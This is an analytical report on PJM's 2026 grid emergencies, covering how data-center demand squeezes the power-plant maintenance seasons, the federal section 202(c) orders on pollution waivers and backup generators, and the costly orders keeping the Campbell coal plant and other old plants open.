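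Recalls had already returned about 10,000 MW to service, but about 61,000 MW, a third of PJM's fleet, was still out. About 15,000 MW of that was unplanned. Based on PJM's summer capacity, the available capacity exceeded Wednesday's demand forecast by about 5,900 MW. Without the recalls, it would have fallen about 4,100 MW short, even before PJM set aside any reserves.

PJM also had two hot spells in September. It issued a Hot Weather Alert for September 2 and 3 and a Maximum Generation Alert for September 3, though storms held the September 2 peak to about 141,500 MW, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (2026). PJM called on demand response in both spells, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026).

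Adding outages to demand gives a better idea of the strain than demand alone:

| Day in 2026 | Peak demand (MW) | Generation out of service (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18 (forecast) | 135,000 | 40,400 | 175,400 |
| July 2 | 168,158 | 18,363 | 186,521 |
| September 1 | 152,800 | 15,502 (August 31) | 168,302 |
| September 17 | 127,000 | 37,916 (September 18) | 164,916 |
| October 14 (forecast) | 113,312 | 61,000 | 174,312 |

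Demand was almost 22,000 MW lower in October than in May, but the totals differed by about 1,100 MW. Each total left PJM with 5,000 to 6,000 MW out of about 180,000 MW.

The September totals left more than 10,000 MW to spare, so they don't fully explain why PJM needed demand response then. PJM was also exporting power to hotter neighbors, and congested transmission lines kept some plants' output from reaching Washington, Maryland and Virginia.

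### Why the repair season is shrinking

Plant owners do most of their major work in spring and fall because people use less heating and air conditioning then. PJM also prohibits most scheduled outages in summer. The fall work runs from mid-September to early December.

PJM can recall a plant from a maintenance outage at a few days' notice. For a planned outage, it only asks the owner to estimate how soon the plant could return, and a plant whose turbine has been taken apart can't return at short notice.

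Souder argues that data centers are making this schedule harder to keep. Most of PJM's new demand comes from them and other large loads, and it barely changes with the weather. New plants and transmission lines aren't coming online fast enough to meet it. He also says hot and cold weather start earlier and last longer, so PJM can no longer count on a quiet spring and fall.

A simple example shows how a constant load affects repairs. Suppose a grid has 180 GW of power plants, keeps 10 GW in reserve, and needs 40 GW of plants out for repairs throughout April and May. Data centers then add 10 GW of demand around the clock. The last two columns show the most generation that can be out of service, which is what remains after demand and reserves.

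| Week | Peak demand before (GW) | Room for outages before (GW) | Room for outages after (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild week in April | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Warm week in early May | 120 | 50 | 40 |
| Hot week in mid-May | 125 | 45 | 35 |
| Hottest week in July | 155 | 15 | 5 |

The data centers raise the July peak by only about 6%, but they reduce the generating capacity that can be offline in the hot week in May by 22%. Repairs used to fit within that limit with 5 GW to spare but now exceed it by 5 GW, so owners have to finish sooner or postpone some of the work. Early May has no spare capacity for more repairs either.

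The room for outages shrinks by an even larger percentage in July, so this grid needs new plants anyway. Building 10 GW of them would restore the original room in every week, although the new plants would need repairs too.

Growth in air conditioning, by contrast, would have raised demand in July but hardly at all in a mild April week, so 10 GW of new plants built for the summer would have left nearly 80 GW of room in April. When air conditioning drives the growth, building for summer peaks also makes the repair season easier. Data center growth doesn't bring that benefit, and if construction falls behind it, the grid loses room in spring and fall as well.

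PJM had about 11,000 MW of data center demand by October. That is 6.5% of its July 2 peak, 8% of its May 19 peak and almost 10% of the demand it forecast for October 14.

### Testing the argument against other causes

Weather explains why these emergencies happened on the days they did. PJM's forecast for May 18 rose by nearly 6,000 MW in three days, and its forecast for October 13 rose by more than 8,000 MW in four days, about three-quarters of its entire data center load. Data centers can't cause changes that fast. In October even Bryson emphasized the weather, saying that unseasonable patterns were "providing fewer days" for repairs.

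But a grid with more room could have absorbed those changes. Without data centers, PJM would have had about 11,000 MW more to spare in October, slightly more than it gained by recalling plants. It probably wouldn't have needed most of its emergency steps, assuming it had the same plants. (It might not have, since lower demand would also have given companies less reason to keep old plants open.)

Repairs that owners put off during the summer are another possible cause. In its June 25 recall, PJM told owners to end maintenance early, and with each Maximum Generation Alert it asks them to consider postponing further maintenance. Some of that work presumably moved to the fall. The 15,000 MW of unplanned outages in October was also above PJM's recent average for forced outages, possibly because generators had run heavily during the summer.

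The backlog was probably not large, though. According to PJM Inside Lines, Dajewski told PJM's members that 70,000 MW of outages was typical for that part of the fall. And repairs postponed in the summer of 2026 can't have caused a shortage in May.

The rules for scheduling outages matter more. Outages rose from 15,502 MW on August 31 to 37,916 MW on September 18, mostly because the summer restrictions on them had ended. This increase of about 22,400 MW is twice PJM's data center load. It helps explain, along with exports and crowded lines, why PJM called on demand response in mid-September even though demand was about 26,000 MW lower than on September 1.

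PJM could spread maintenance out by allowing more of it in summer, but a plant taken apart in late June might not be running again by July 2. The rules on when plants go offline for maintenance were reasonable when spring and fall had plenty of spare capacity, but they work less well as that capacity shrinks.

Transmission lines need repairs in the same months, and PJM is also replacing and upgrading many of them. Taking a line out of service can keep available power from reaching where it is needed, as happened near Columbus in May. Some of this construction is meant to serve new large loads, so data centers can make the repair season harder to manage even before they use any power.

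PJM's use of demand response supports Souder's view that the problem is growing. PJM used it on 15 days between the start of 2025 and mid-October 2026, compared with eight in the previous ten years. At least five of the nine days in 2026 fell in the repair season: two in May, at least one in mid-September and two in October. PJM may also have become more willing to use demand response, so scarcity may not explain the whole increase.

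PJM has an interest in this argument because it is trying to get more power plants built, but its basic point holds up. Data centers use up spare capacity that plant owners need in order to take plants offline for repairs. When spare capacity is low, unusual heat or a line outage can cause an emergency. The claim that hot weather now regularly starts earlier and ends later has weaker support, because Souder and Bryson gave no long-term temperature figures.

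Postponing more of the work until late fall would also be risky, because owners need their plants back in service before the winter cold arrives. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026) forecasts a winter peak of about 147,500 MW, which would be a winter record and is about 11,000 MW more than PJM served in May.

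## Federal orders on pollution limits and data centers' backup generators

PJM had federal emergency authority during each of its emergencies from May to October 2026. In those months Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued 16 short-term orders for hot weather, counting extensions, and nine of them went to PJM. The orders granted two powers. One let power plants keep running after they reached the limits in their pollution permits, and 94 generating units in PJM used it in early July alone. The other let grid operators move data centers and other large customers onto their own backup generators as a last step before rolling blackouts. PJM came close to using that power on July 2 but never did.

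### What section 202(c) allows

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935 and appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, lets the Secretary of Energy act in wartime or after finding that an emergency exists. The emergency can arise from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, power lines, plants, or the fuel or water to run them, or from "other causes". The Secretary may then order whatever temporary connections, generation, delivery or transmission of power would best meet the emergency and serve the public interest, without holding a hearing, giving notice or waiting for a grid operator to ask.

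The Energy Department's rules, in the eCFR's *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981), are narrower. They define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which may come from bad weather, breakdowns or a jump in demand. A long shortage caused by poor planning can also qualify, but the utility must then make its own firm arrangements to avoid needing repeated orders.

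Congress added rules on pollution in 2015. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last at most 90 days, although the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the federal agency responsible for that law. The order cannot require plants to run for more hours than are necessary to meet the emergency, and it has to follow environmental law as far as practicable. A company that breaks a pollution rule to comply with the order faces no fine, prosecution or citizen lawsuit. That protection covers what the company did while the order was in force, even if a court later overturns the order.

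Without a federal order, the owner of a plant near its pollution limit has to ask the environmental regulator, often a state or local one, for a temporary variance. In its emergency manual, PJM (2026) reserves such requests for times when blackouts are imminent but a few hours remain to explain the situation to the regulator. That could work for one or two plants, but a single federal order in July covered about 600 generating units.

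Companies affected by an order can agree among themselves on who pays whom. If they can't, the Energy Department refers the question to FERC, which sets a just and reasonable rate. FERC can hold its hearing after the order takes effect, so a company may have to run its generators before the price is settled.

### The heat orders from May to October

In January 2026 Wright wrote to grid operators across the country, offering to order customers' backup generators to run if there weren't enough ordinary power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as a "seemingly novel" use of the law. ERCOT received such an order on January 24, just before a severe winter storm, and PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, received theirs two days later.

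The table lists the hot weather orders in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Each order's full number begins with 202-26, and a letter marks an extension.

| Order | Recipient | Dates in force | Plants may exceed permits | Backup generators as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | PJM | May 18 to 20 | | Yes |
| 27 | Duke | June 11 to 12 | Yes | |
| 32, 32A | PJM | June 30 to July 6 | Yes | |
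| 33, 33A | PJM | June 30 to July 7 | | Yes |
| 34 | Duke | July 2 to 6 | Yes | |
| 35 | PJM | July 14 to 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 36 | SPP | July 20 to 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 37, 37A | SPP | July 26 to August 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 41 | PJM | September 1 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 43 | Duke | September 3 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 45 | PJM | September 17 to 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 48 | Duke | September 18 to 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | PJM | October 13 to 16 | Yes | Yes |

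(The Department's list has No. 36 in force as soon as Wright issued it, but the order itself set a start time just before midnight.)

Until early July, PJM applied separately for authority over data centers' backup generators, on June 27, and for relief from pollution limits, on June 29. Every heat order from July 14 on combined the two, so a grid operator that wanted help with a few plants near their permit limits also received authority over the backup generators.

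Neither MISO nor ERCOT received a heat order, even during MISO's EEA 2 on July 15 or when Texas set its record.

### A close look at the order of July 3

The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) extended the backup authority that PJM had held since 11:59 p.m. on June 30. PJM asked to keep it through July 6, and Wright granted it through July 7.

The order applies to backup generation, including both batteries and engines, at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. It sets no minimum size, but Bryson had defined a large load in his June 27 application as a site with peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single grid connection, about as much as 12,500 Texas homes use at peak. He added that PJM might change the threshold in later requests.

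The order exempts generators that serve a critical need, including those for defense and homeland security sites, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities, and similar sites. The gas exemption protects the power supply, because many power plants depend on pipelines that need electricity.

PJM could direct the remaining generators to run only during an EEA 3 or as a last resort before declaring one. Any generator it directed to run would have to do so. PJM would then have one day to send the Energy Department a list of every generator it had called on. The owners would have to keep monitoring and recording their emissions as far as feasible. The normal limits would apply again when the order expired.

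The order also bars these generators from counting as capacity resources. PJM therefore can't treat them as part of the supply it secures in advance, and their owners can't use the order to collect the capacity price. Owners can recover their costs through rates filed with FERC, but the order doesn't set a price.

When it explained the extension, the Department wrote that on the evening of July 2 "conditions nearly compelled PJM to direct backup generation resources". The claim came from PJM's own application, and PJM had a reason to stress how close it had come. But the claim is consistent with the formal warning that PJM gave large loads 23 minutes before demand peaked. That warning covered only the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion, so the claim is also consistent with the comfortable reserves that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association found across the region.

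The case for extending the order was weaker. Wright found that demand had risen abruptly compared with earlier forecasts, but PJM expected only about 140,000 MW on each of the next two days, about 28,000 MW less than on July 2. About 18,100 MW of generation was out of service at the July 3 peak. With the same outages, PJM's summer capacity would have exceeded the weekend forecast by about 22,000 MW. A region-wide shortage was therefore very unlikely, and a failure on the lines into Maryland and Virginia was the more plausible danger.

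### How a data center would get the order

On June 24, three days before Bryson's application, PJM's members approved a procedure for using backup generators. PJM first has to call on all its demand response, declare an EEA 2 and order every available plant to run. It then issues a warning with the number of megawatts of large load it may need to move to backup generators. If these steps aren't enough, it issues an "Emergency Use of Back-up Generators Action", and the large loads have 15 minutes to switch. It calls first on large loads in the areas short of power.

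In a region-wide shortage, PJM would declare an EEA 3 as soon as it issued the action, so an EEA 3 could begin when data centers are running on diesel but no homes have been disconnected. PJM keeps its 5% voltage reduction for later because it counts the reduction toward its reserves.

A separate version of the procedure deals with overloaded lines and low voltage in one area, and the July 2 warning was of this type. This version may allow PJM to use the generators in situations the order doesn't cover. Bryson had asked for permission to use them when power flows reached the limit on a critical group of lines. The operative paragraph of No. 33A doesn't mention such limits, only an EEA 3, which it equates with cutting power to ordinary customers. PJM could argue that an imminent local blackout meets that test, but the wording is open to dispute.

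To reach data centers, PJM alerts the companies that own the transmission lines, which contact local utilities and power suppliers, which then contact the customers. All of this has to happen within the 15 minutes. In April, PJM (2026) asked transmission owners how much load could switch immediately, how much within 30 minutes or an hour, and how much would need longer, which suggests that it expected some sites to miss the deadline. PJM scheduled a drill for May 19, which turned out to be the busiest day of the May heat wave, when a real backup order was in force.

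Speed matters because shortages can develop quickly. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), sent to data center owners in January, warned that PJM could move from calling on demand response to an EEA 3 in a short time if capacity was low. SPP went from EEA 1 to EEA 3 in 29 minutes in July.

### What power plants did with the pollution waiver

Plants made much more use of the other power. Dajewski reported how many units ran above their limits in early July, and Dajewski did the same for the middle of the month:

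| PJM | Early July (No. 32) | Mid-July (No. 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Units eligible | 594, about 20.4 GW | 609, about 25.3 GW |
| Units that ran above permit limits | 94, about 3.25 GW | 23, about 5.47 GW |
| Plants where those units were | 17 | 20 |
| Total hours above limits | 1,107 | 692 |
| Average size of those units | 35 MW | 238 MW |
| Average hours per unit | 12 | 30 |

(The averages in the last two rows follow from the figures above them.)

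In early July, many small units exceeded their limits for about half a day each. Two weeks later, fewer but much larger units exceeded theirs for more than a day each. If all units in each period ran at full power for the same number of hours, the extra generation came to about 38,000 megawatt-hours in early July and 165,000 in mid-July. The mid-July total is about what PJM supplied in its busiest hour on July 2. Both totals are rough estimates because the largest units may have run for more or fewer hours than the smallest.

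The 3.25 GW is the combined capacity of all the units that exceeded a limit at some point, though they may never have all done so at once. Even if all of them had been unavailable at the July 2 peak, the region would still have had about 3 GW above its required reserves, based on the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's figure. Losing plants near Baltimore or Washington would have mattered more, because power from elsewhere couldn't easily have replaced their output.

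PJM decides when plants on the list may use the waiver. It kept changing the list as owners reported problems, and the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) includes a version from 5:15 pm on July 2, 15 minutes after PJM declared its EEA 2. In mid-July, Dajewski said confusion over which plants the order applied to was one of the main challenges. PJM had to send owners a notice that it needed the listed plants from July 15 to 17, although the order ran until July 21.

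PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) lists two units that ran under the waiver on July 6, after thunderstorms had cooled the region. One, at the Cordova plant, ran for 24 hours, and the other, at the Wagner plant in Maryland, ran for one. A long run on a mild day isn't necessarily an abuse. If a permit limits emissions over a whole year, for example, every hour a plant runs after reaching that limit would violate it without the waiver. But the law allows such operation only in the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and the report doesn't explain why Cordova was needed all day.

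Under the mid-July waiver, large plants were exceeding their pollution limits even though PJM hadn't called on demand response, which pays customers to cut back. Some of the extra power may in effect have gone to the Midwest, since PJM was sending MISO about 6 GW on July 15. That may well have been sensible, because MISO was in an EEA 2. PJM can use the pollution waiver whenever it judges a plant necessary for reliability, but it has to try nearly everything else before it can move data centers onto backup power.

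### Whether backup generators ever ran

PJM had authority over backup generators on 30 days between May 18 and October 15 but never used it. SPP probably didn't use its authority either. Its first order took effect after the July 20 emergency had eased, and it reported nothing close to another EEA 3 while its later orders were in force. Whether Duke used its authority is less clear. On October 1 the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was unclear how much grid operators had used backup generators under any of the orders.

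Some customers' generators started on July 2 and 3 as part of PJM's small emergency class of demand response, which doesn't depend on a federal order.

The best documented use of backup power under a federal order came in winter. On February 2, more than 100 organizations in Florida ran about 300 MW of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*. A utility there reported that hundreds of Publix grocery stores had used their generators during the storm. Most of these customers were much smaller than the data centers PJM's procedure is meant for.

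In another version of that fact sheet, the Department of Energy called the winter backup orders "the largest demand response program in American history". That can only refer to the amount of generation the orders made available, because the 300 MW that ran in Florida was about a twentieth of the 6,100 MW of ordinary demand response that PJM expected from its customers on July 2.

### Has the power become routine?

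The Congressional Research Service lists 39 events from 2000 to October 1, 2026 that led to section 202(c) orders. Fourteen began in 2026 and nine in 2025. No earlier year had more than two. Ten of the 2026 events were heat waves, compared with five in all earlier years, all five since 2020. The October order to PJM came too late to be included.

The count slightly exaggerates the change because a heat wave that led to orders for both PJM and Duke is counted twice. But the orders also now cover more units for longer. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the Department let 17 units exceed their limits for four hours on each of two days. The mid-July order to PJM covered 609 units for a week.

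Heat alone does not explain these orders. PJM's demand passed 160 GW in June 2025, but the Congressional Research Service lists no heat order for PJM that year. In mid-July 2026, PJM received one for a peak of 159 GW. Federal policy also changed. An April 2025 executive order told the Department to speed up emergency orders, and Wright's letter of January 2026 invited operators to ask for backup authority. PJM's June application opened by citing that letter.

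PJM now treats an order as part of preparing for extreme weather. Its manual includes a step for notifying the Department when it expects to need one. Wright granted all of PJM's 2026 heat requests within three days, including one on September 1 that he granted the same day. Obtaining an order has become routine for PJM and Duke, but not for the Midwest and Texas, at least in summer.

POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* counted more orders and extensions since May 2025 than in any comparable period in the past two decades. Heat is not the main reason for this growth. Winter Storm Fern and the cold that followed led to 20 orders in eight days of January, more than all the heat orders from May to October, and many other orders since 2025 have kept old plants from retiring.

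### The case for using backup generators

If PJM were 1,000 MW short at 6 pm on a 100°F day, it could have utilities cut off around 250,000 homes (by ERCOT's rule of thumb) or have ten 100 MW data centers switch to generators they already own. The homes would lose air conditioning in dangerous heat. If the switch went well, the data centers would keep working. It is hard to see a good reason to cut off the homes instead, and this is the main argument for the orders.

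The Department of Energy estimated in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) that more than 35 GW of backup generation sits unused nationwide and that power outages cost Americans $44 billion a year. Neither number shows how much an order could achieve. The 35 GW is spread across the country, some of it may serve exempt sites, and PJM can use only capacity that can switch within 15 minutes. The $44 billion covers outages of all kinds, including those caused by storms. Backup generators at data centers wouldn't have prevented the storm outages in Houston and Michigan in July, for example.

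### Diesel exhaust near homes

Many backup generators burn diesel and have weaker pollution controls than power plants. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, argues that repeatedly relying on "highly polluting backups" will harm the health of nearby residents and add to greenhouse gas emissions. The concern is strongest in places like Northern Virginia, where many data centers are close together and an order could start their generators at once on a hot day when air quality may already be poor.

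The backup generator orders caused no such pollution in PJM, because PJM never told the generators to run. If it did, they would probably run for a few hours on an evening when the alternative was a blackout, which would also lead people to start generators. The extra pollution in July came from power plants using the waiver. PJM's daily compliance reports list each unit's hours of operation but not its tons of pollution, so they don't show how much harm the pollution did. The Center's objection would be much stronger if the backup orders led to frequent use of the generators.

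### Risks to data centers and the grid

Switching to backup power carries some risk for a data center. Batteries keep the servers running while the generators start. If a generator fails, some servers may lose power, and a site already running on generators has little other backup. The longer the generators run, the more likely a breakdown becomes and the more fuel the site needs.

PJM made its procedure less abrupt before the summer. An early draft would have had utilities disconnect data centers remotely, or send crews to do it by hand, so that the generators would start automatically. In a marked-up version, PJM (2026) struck out most of that language and instead asked the data centers to "operate on back-up generation." This lets a site start and check its engines before it leaves the grid, although backup systems are also meant to handle a sudden loss of grid power.

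Switching data centers to backup generators could also disturb the grid, as happened when about 1,500 MW of load, mostly from data centers, dropped off the eastern grid at once. PJM would choose how many megawatts to move, and after an emergency involving local lines it would return the sites to grid power in steps. That should make a planned switch safer than an accidental one, but PJM hasn't yet tried it at scale in a real emergency.

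### Whether the Secretary can give orders to customers

Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require the generation and delivery of electricity, and it doesn't mention customers. The Department's 1981 rules apply it to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing power, and describe such a corporation as a "utility". A data center company owns generators, but it isn't a utility in the usual sense.

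In its January notice, PJM told data centers that the order was a requirement. But it left local utilities to carry out the order, acting "consistent with law", and said it would need more coordination with the states, which regulate those utilities. In May and June, PJM asked Wright to make clear that utilities could disconnect data centers. No. 33A authorizes PJM to call on utilities to carry out the order but doesn't mention disconnection.

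The Department's best reply is that utilities can already cut off any customer during an EEA 3 to save the wider grid, and that an order letting a data center keep working on its own power burdens it less than a blackout would. This argument is persuasive once a blackout is imminent, but less persuasive as a basis for making a company burn its own fuel, at a price nobody has set, to prevent one.

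A federal appeals court ruled in September that the Department can use the law only for reliability risks that require an immediate response from the Department in particular. The case concerned a Michigan coal plant that the Department had kept from retiring. A heat order lasting a few days fits that limit much better than an order to keep a plant open for months. The ruling doesn't settle whether the Secretary's authority extends to customers' generators.

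### Whether the orders discourage planning

A grid operator that can always get an emergency order has less reason to prepare for the next emergency. The Center for Progressive Reform objects that the orders come without real plans for more clean generation, or for making data centers build their own. Luke (2026), a geographer, makes a milder version of the argument in *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*. Luke accepts diesel generators as an emergency measure but wants data centers and utilities to invest in smaller energy sources elsewhere on the grid, which could also lower prices and pollution.

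Backup generators don't count as capacity, so PJM can't use them to meet its supply requirements. A federal order therefore doesn't reduce the amount of generation PJM has to secure for future summers.

The pollution waiver has no such safeguard. The plants that use it already earn capacity payments, and an owner that expects a waiver in every heat wave has less reason to install better controls or save its permitted hours for the hottest days. Eligible generation grew by almost 5 GW between the two July orders. That could reflect better reporting or plants nearing their annual limits, but it could also mean that owners were coming to rely on the waivers.

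Federal orders could give data centers a useful incentive to sign up their backup generators for demand response, if their permits allow it. A site in demand response earns a known payment and gets more notice than one that waits for a federal order, which gets 15 minutes' notice and has to argue at FERC over its costs. This is a good reason to sign up only for companies that expect PJM to use the order.

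## Federal orders that keep old power plants open

The heat orders lasted days or weeks. Since May 2025 Wright has also used section 202(c) to keep power plants from closing, through 90-day orders that he has repeatedly renewed. By May 2026 he had stopped six coal and oil plants from retiring as planned, according to Inside Climate News. The first was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. By the end of June 2026, keeping it open had cost $259 million more than the plant earned from selling power.

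### The Campbell plant

Campbell is a 64-year-old, 1,420 MW plant on the shore of Lake Michigan. In 2021 its main owner, the utility Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant 15 years early, and later set the date at May 31, 2025. As part of its replacement plan, Consumers bought a 1,200 MW gas plant in Covert, Michigan. State regulators and MISO approved the closure. They found that the replacements would meet reliability standards, more than make up for the lost power and cost less, according to *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on the first order.

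Wright issued that order eight days before the closing date and has renewed it six times. The end dates for the first six orders come from the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026).

| | Order | Issued | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202-25-3 | May 23, 2025 | August 21, 2025 |
| 2 | 202-25-7 | August 20, 2025 | November 19, 2025 |
| 3 | 202-25-9 | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
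| 4 | 202-26-16 | February 2026 | May 18, 2026 |
| 5 | 202-26-22 | May 2026 | August 16, 2026 |
| 6 | 202-26-39 | August 14, 2026 | November 14, 2026 |
| 7 | 202-26-51 | November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 |

The fifth order was in force during MISO's emergency on July 15.

These orders require Consumers to keep Campbell ready to run and MISO to use "economic dispatch", which means running the plant when its power is cheaper than the alternatives, so it doesn't have to run all the time. From January to May 2026 it produced 1,431,336 megawatt-hours, an average of about 395 MW, or 28% of its capacity.

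### What it costs to keep Campbell open

Consumers' parent company, CMS Energy (2026), reports the plant's net cost, which is what remains after subtracting the money Campbell earns in MISO's market. Combining its figures with earlier ones from Utility Dive gives the cost for three periods:

| Period | Days | Total cost | Market revenue | Net cost | Net cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 23 to August 20, 2025 | 90 | $120 million | $78 million | $42 million | $467,000 |
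| August 21, 2025 to March 31, 2026 | 223 | $281 million | $143 million | $138 million | $619,000 |
| April 1 to June 30, 2026 | 91 | $97 million | $18 million | $79 million | $868,000 |
| All | 404 | $498 million | $239 million | $259 million | $641,000 |

Campbell covered almost two-thirds of its costs in the summer of 2025 but less than a fifth in the spring of 2026. Demand and prices are usually lower in spring, and owners do much of their maintenance then, so a plant that has to stay available all year loses the most money when the grid needs it least. (The spring figures are the difference between two running totals, so they may include corrections to earlier months.)

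The cost per megawatt-hour is harder to work out, because the output figures cover only January to May. If Campbell ran at the same average rate for all 404 days, it generated about 3.8 million megawatt-hours. At that output, each megawatt-hour cost about $130 to produce and earned about $62 in the market, leaving customers to cover the remaining $68.

The plant probably ran more than that in the summer of 2025, when its revenue was higher. With 50% more output over the whole period, it would have earned about $42 per megawatt-hour, leaving customers to cover another $45. At either output level, market revenue covered 48% of the plant's costs.

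One reason for the gap is that Wright's orders bar Campbell from counting as a capacity resource, so it can't earn the capacity price that other plants receive for being available at peak times. Because Campbell doesn't count, MISO's utilities still have to secure enough capacity without it, and customers will pay for both the plant and that capacity.

The cost had passed $300 million by late October, according to *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms* (Martucci, 2026). At the average daily rate so far, it would reach about $400 million when the seventh order ends in February.

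### Who pays for it

Consumers Energy asked FERC in June 2025 to spread the cost across MISO's North and Central regions, because Wright had declared an emergency in both. FERC agreed in August 2025, so customers in states such as Minnesota will help pay for a plant in Michigan.

If all 42 million of MISO's customers shared the $259 million equally, each would pay about $6. The real figure will be somewhat higher, because customers in MISO's South region are exempt.

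Much of this bill doesn't seem to have reached customers yet. In March 2026, FERC rejected MISO's first proposed rule for dividing the cost, and MISO submitted another in April. When CMS Energy reported its results in late July, FERC had approved neither the new rule nor Consumers' request to collect the first $42 million. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said in May that the orders had already cost ratepayers $180 million (Allnutt, 2026, *'Weekend at Bernie's' coal plant costs ratepayers $180 million*). That figure matches the net cost through March, but Consumers was still waiting for permission to collect it.

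### The other plants

Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), a law firm's summary from June, lists four other coal plants under these orders. POWER adds two units in Pennsylvania that burn gas or oil. The sizes below are approximate.

| Plant | State | Fuel | Size | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schahfer, Units 17 and 18 | Indiana | Coal | 850 MW | MISO |
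| Eddystone, Units 3 and 4 | Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 MW | PJM |
| Centralia, Unit 2 | Washington | Coal | 730 MW | Northwest |
| Craig, Unit 1 | Colorado | Coal | 446 MW | SPP West |
| Culley, Unit 2 | Indiana | Coal | 100 MW | MISO |

Including Campbell, the six plants have about 4.3 GW of capacity, of which about 3.5 GW is coal-fired. The Department of Energy says in *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that the administration saved more than 17 GW of coal power from going offline in 2025. The orders can account for only about a fifth of that. Most of the rest presumably comes from plants whose owners postponed closure without an order.

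### Is a forecast shortage an emergency?

Wright's case for the orders starts with forecasts. In the August order, he cited a January NERC assessment that rated MISO at high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five years, as data centers add demand and older plants close. Projects in MISO's fast-track program for new plants are at least three years from operating, and buyers of large gas turbines may wait up to seven years. POWER reported that the Department had also relied on a survey of MISO's utilities that projected capacity deficits of 1.4 GW in 2027, almost exactly the Campbell plant's capacity, and 8.2 GW by 2030.

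Demand has also been higher than planners expected. MISO's 2025 peaks, 121.6 GW in summer and 108.8 GW in winter, met or exceeded the levels in NERC's extreme scenarios. Consumers made its closure plan in 2021, before the rush to build data centers. It has since agreed to supply 1 GW to one planned data center, and its chief executive has described another 9 GW of possible projects.

Other parts of the order are weaker. Wright pointed to dozens of MISO alerts in 2025, but many such alerts are routine. He quoted NERC's warning that extreme conditions in the summer of 2026 could lead to energy emergencies but left out that NERC rated MISO's overall risk as normal. As evidence of data centers' growing need for power, he noted that more than 20 AI companies operate in Michigan, but a software company's office may use no more electricity than any other office.

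His second argument is that closing a plant is hard to undo. Workers leave, permits and fuel contracts lapse, and once the owner starts taking equipment apart, a restart could take years. If Wright lets Campbell close and the shortage then arrives, he can't reopen it in time, whereas keeping it open unnecessarily costs customers some money.

This is a good reason to think carefully before closing a large plant. But it gives emergency orders no obvious end point, because closing Campbell will be just as irreversible when each 90-day order expires. Wright wrote that the emergency was likely to continue "in subsequent years".

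Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups argue that there was no emergency. Michigan and MISO had studied Campbell's closure for years and approved it, with replacements lined up. According to the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, a consumer advocate, joined the Sierra Club and others in asking the Department to reconsider its order for Schahfer, and the organization of state regulators in MISO's territory also asked it to do so. Earthjustice, which represents some of the environmental groups, puts Campbell's cost at more than $600,000 a day, which is consistent with CMS Energy's figures.

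The critics' weakest point is the replacement plan. The Covert plant already existed when Consumers bought it, so the purchase secured power for Consumers' customers but didn't add a new plant to the Midwest's total supply. Closing Campbell would reduce that total until someone builds new capacity.

But in the same auction report that Wright quoted on the need for more plants, MISO wrote that the capacity offered to it had grown more than demand. A deficit forecast for 2027 or 2030 is a reason to build faster, and perhaps for Michigan to reconsider the closing date, but it doesn't show that MISO was about to run short in May 2025.

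### The court ruling of September 2026

On September 11 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. It was the first court decision on any of the plant retention orders, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026).

The judges rejected the administration's argument that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed. They held that section 202(c) applies only when inadequate supply risks substantial harm and the danger calls for immediate action by the Department rather than the states.

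Judge Cornelia Pillard, who wrote the opinion, relied partly on the order of the statute's subsections. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a company to connect to another or sell it power, but only if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes last and requires no such request. Pillard took this as a sign that Congress meant 202(c) as a last resort, for when states, utilities and grid operators can't or won't act.

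She also pointed out that states have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century. The Department's reading would allow it to order its preferred power sources in any state to run. That would invite "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute", she wrote (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Earlier administrations had used the provision for only a few days at a time, during extreme weather (Plumer, 2026, *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running*).

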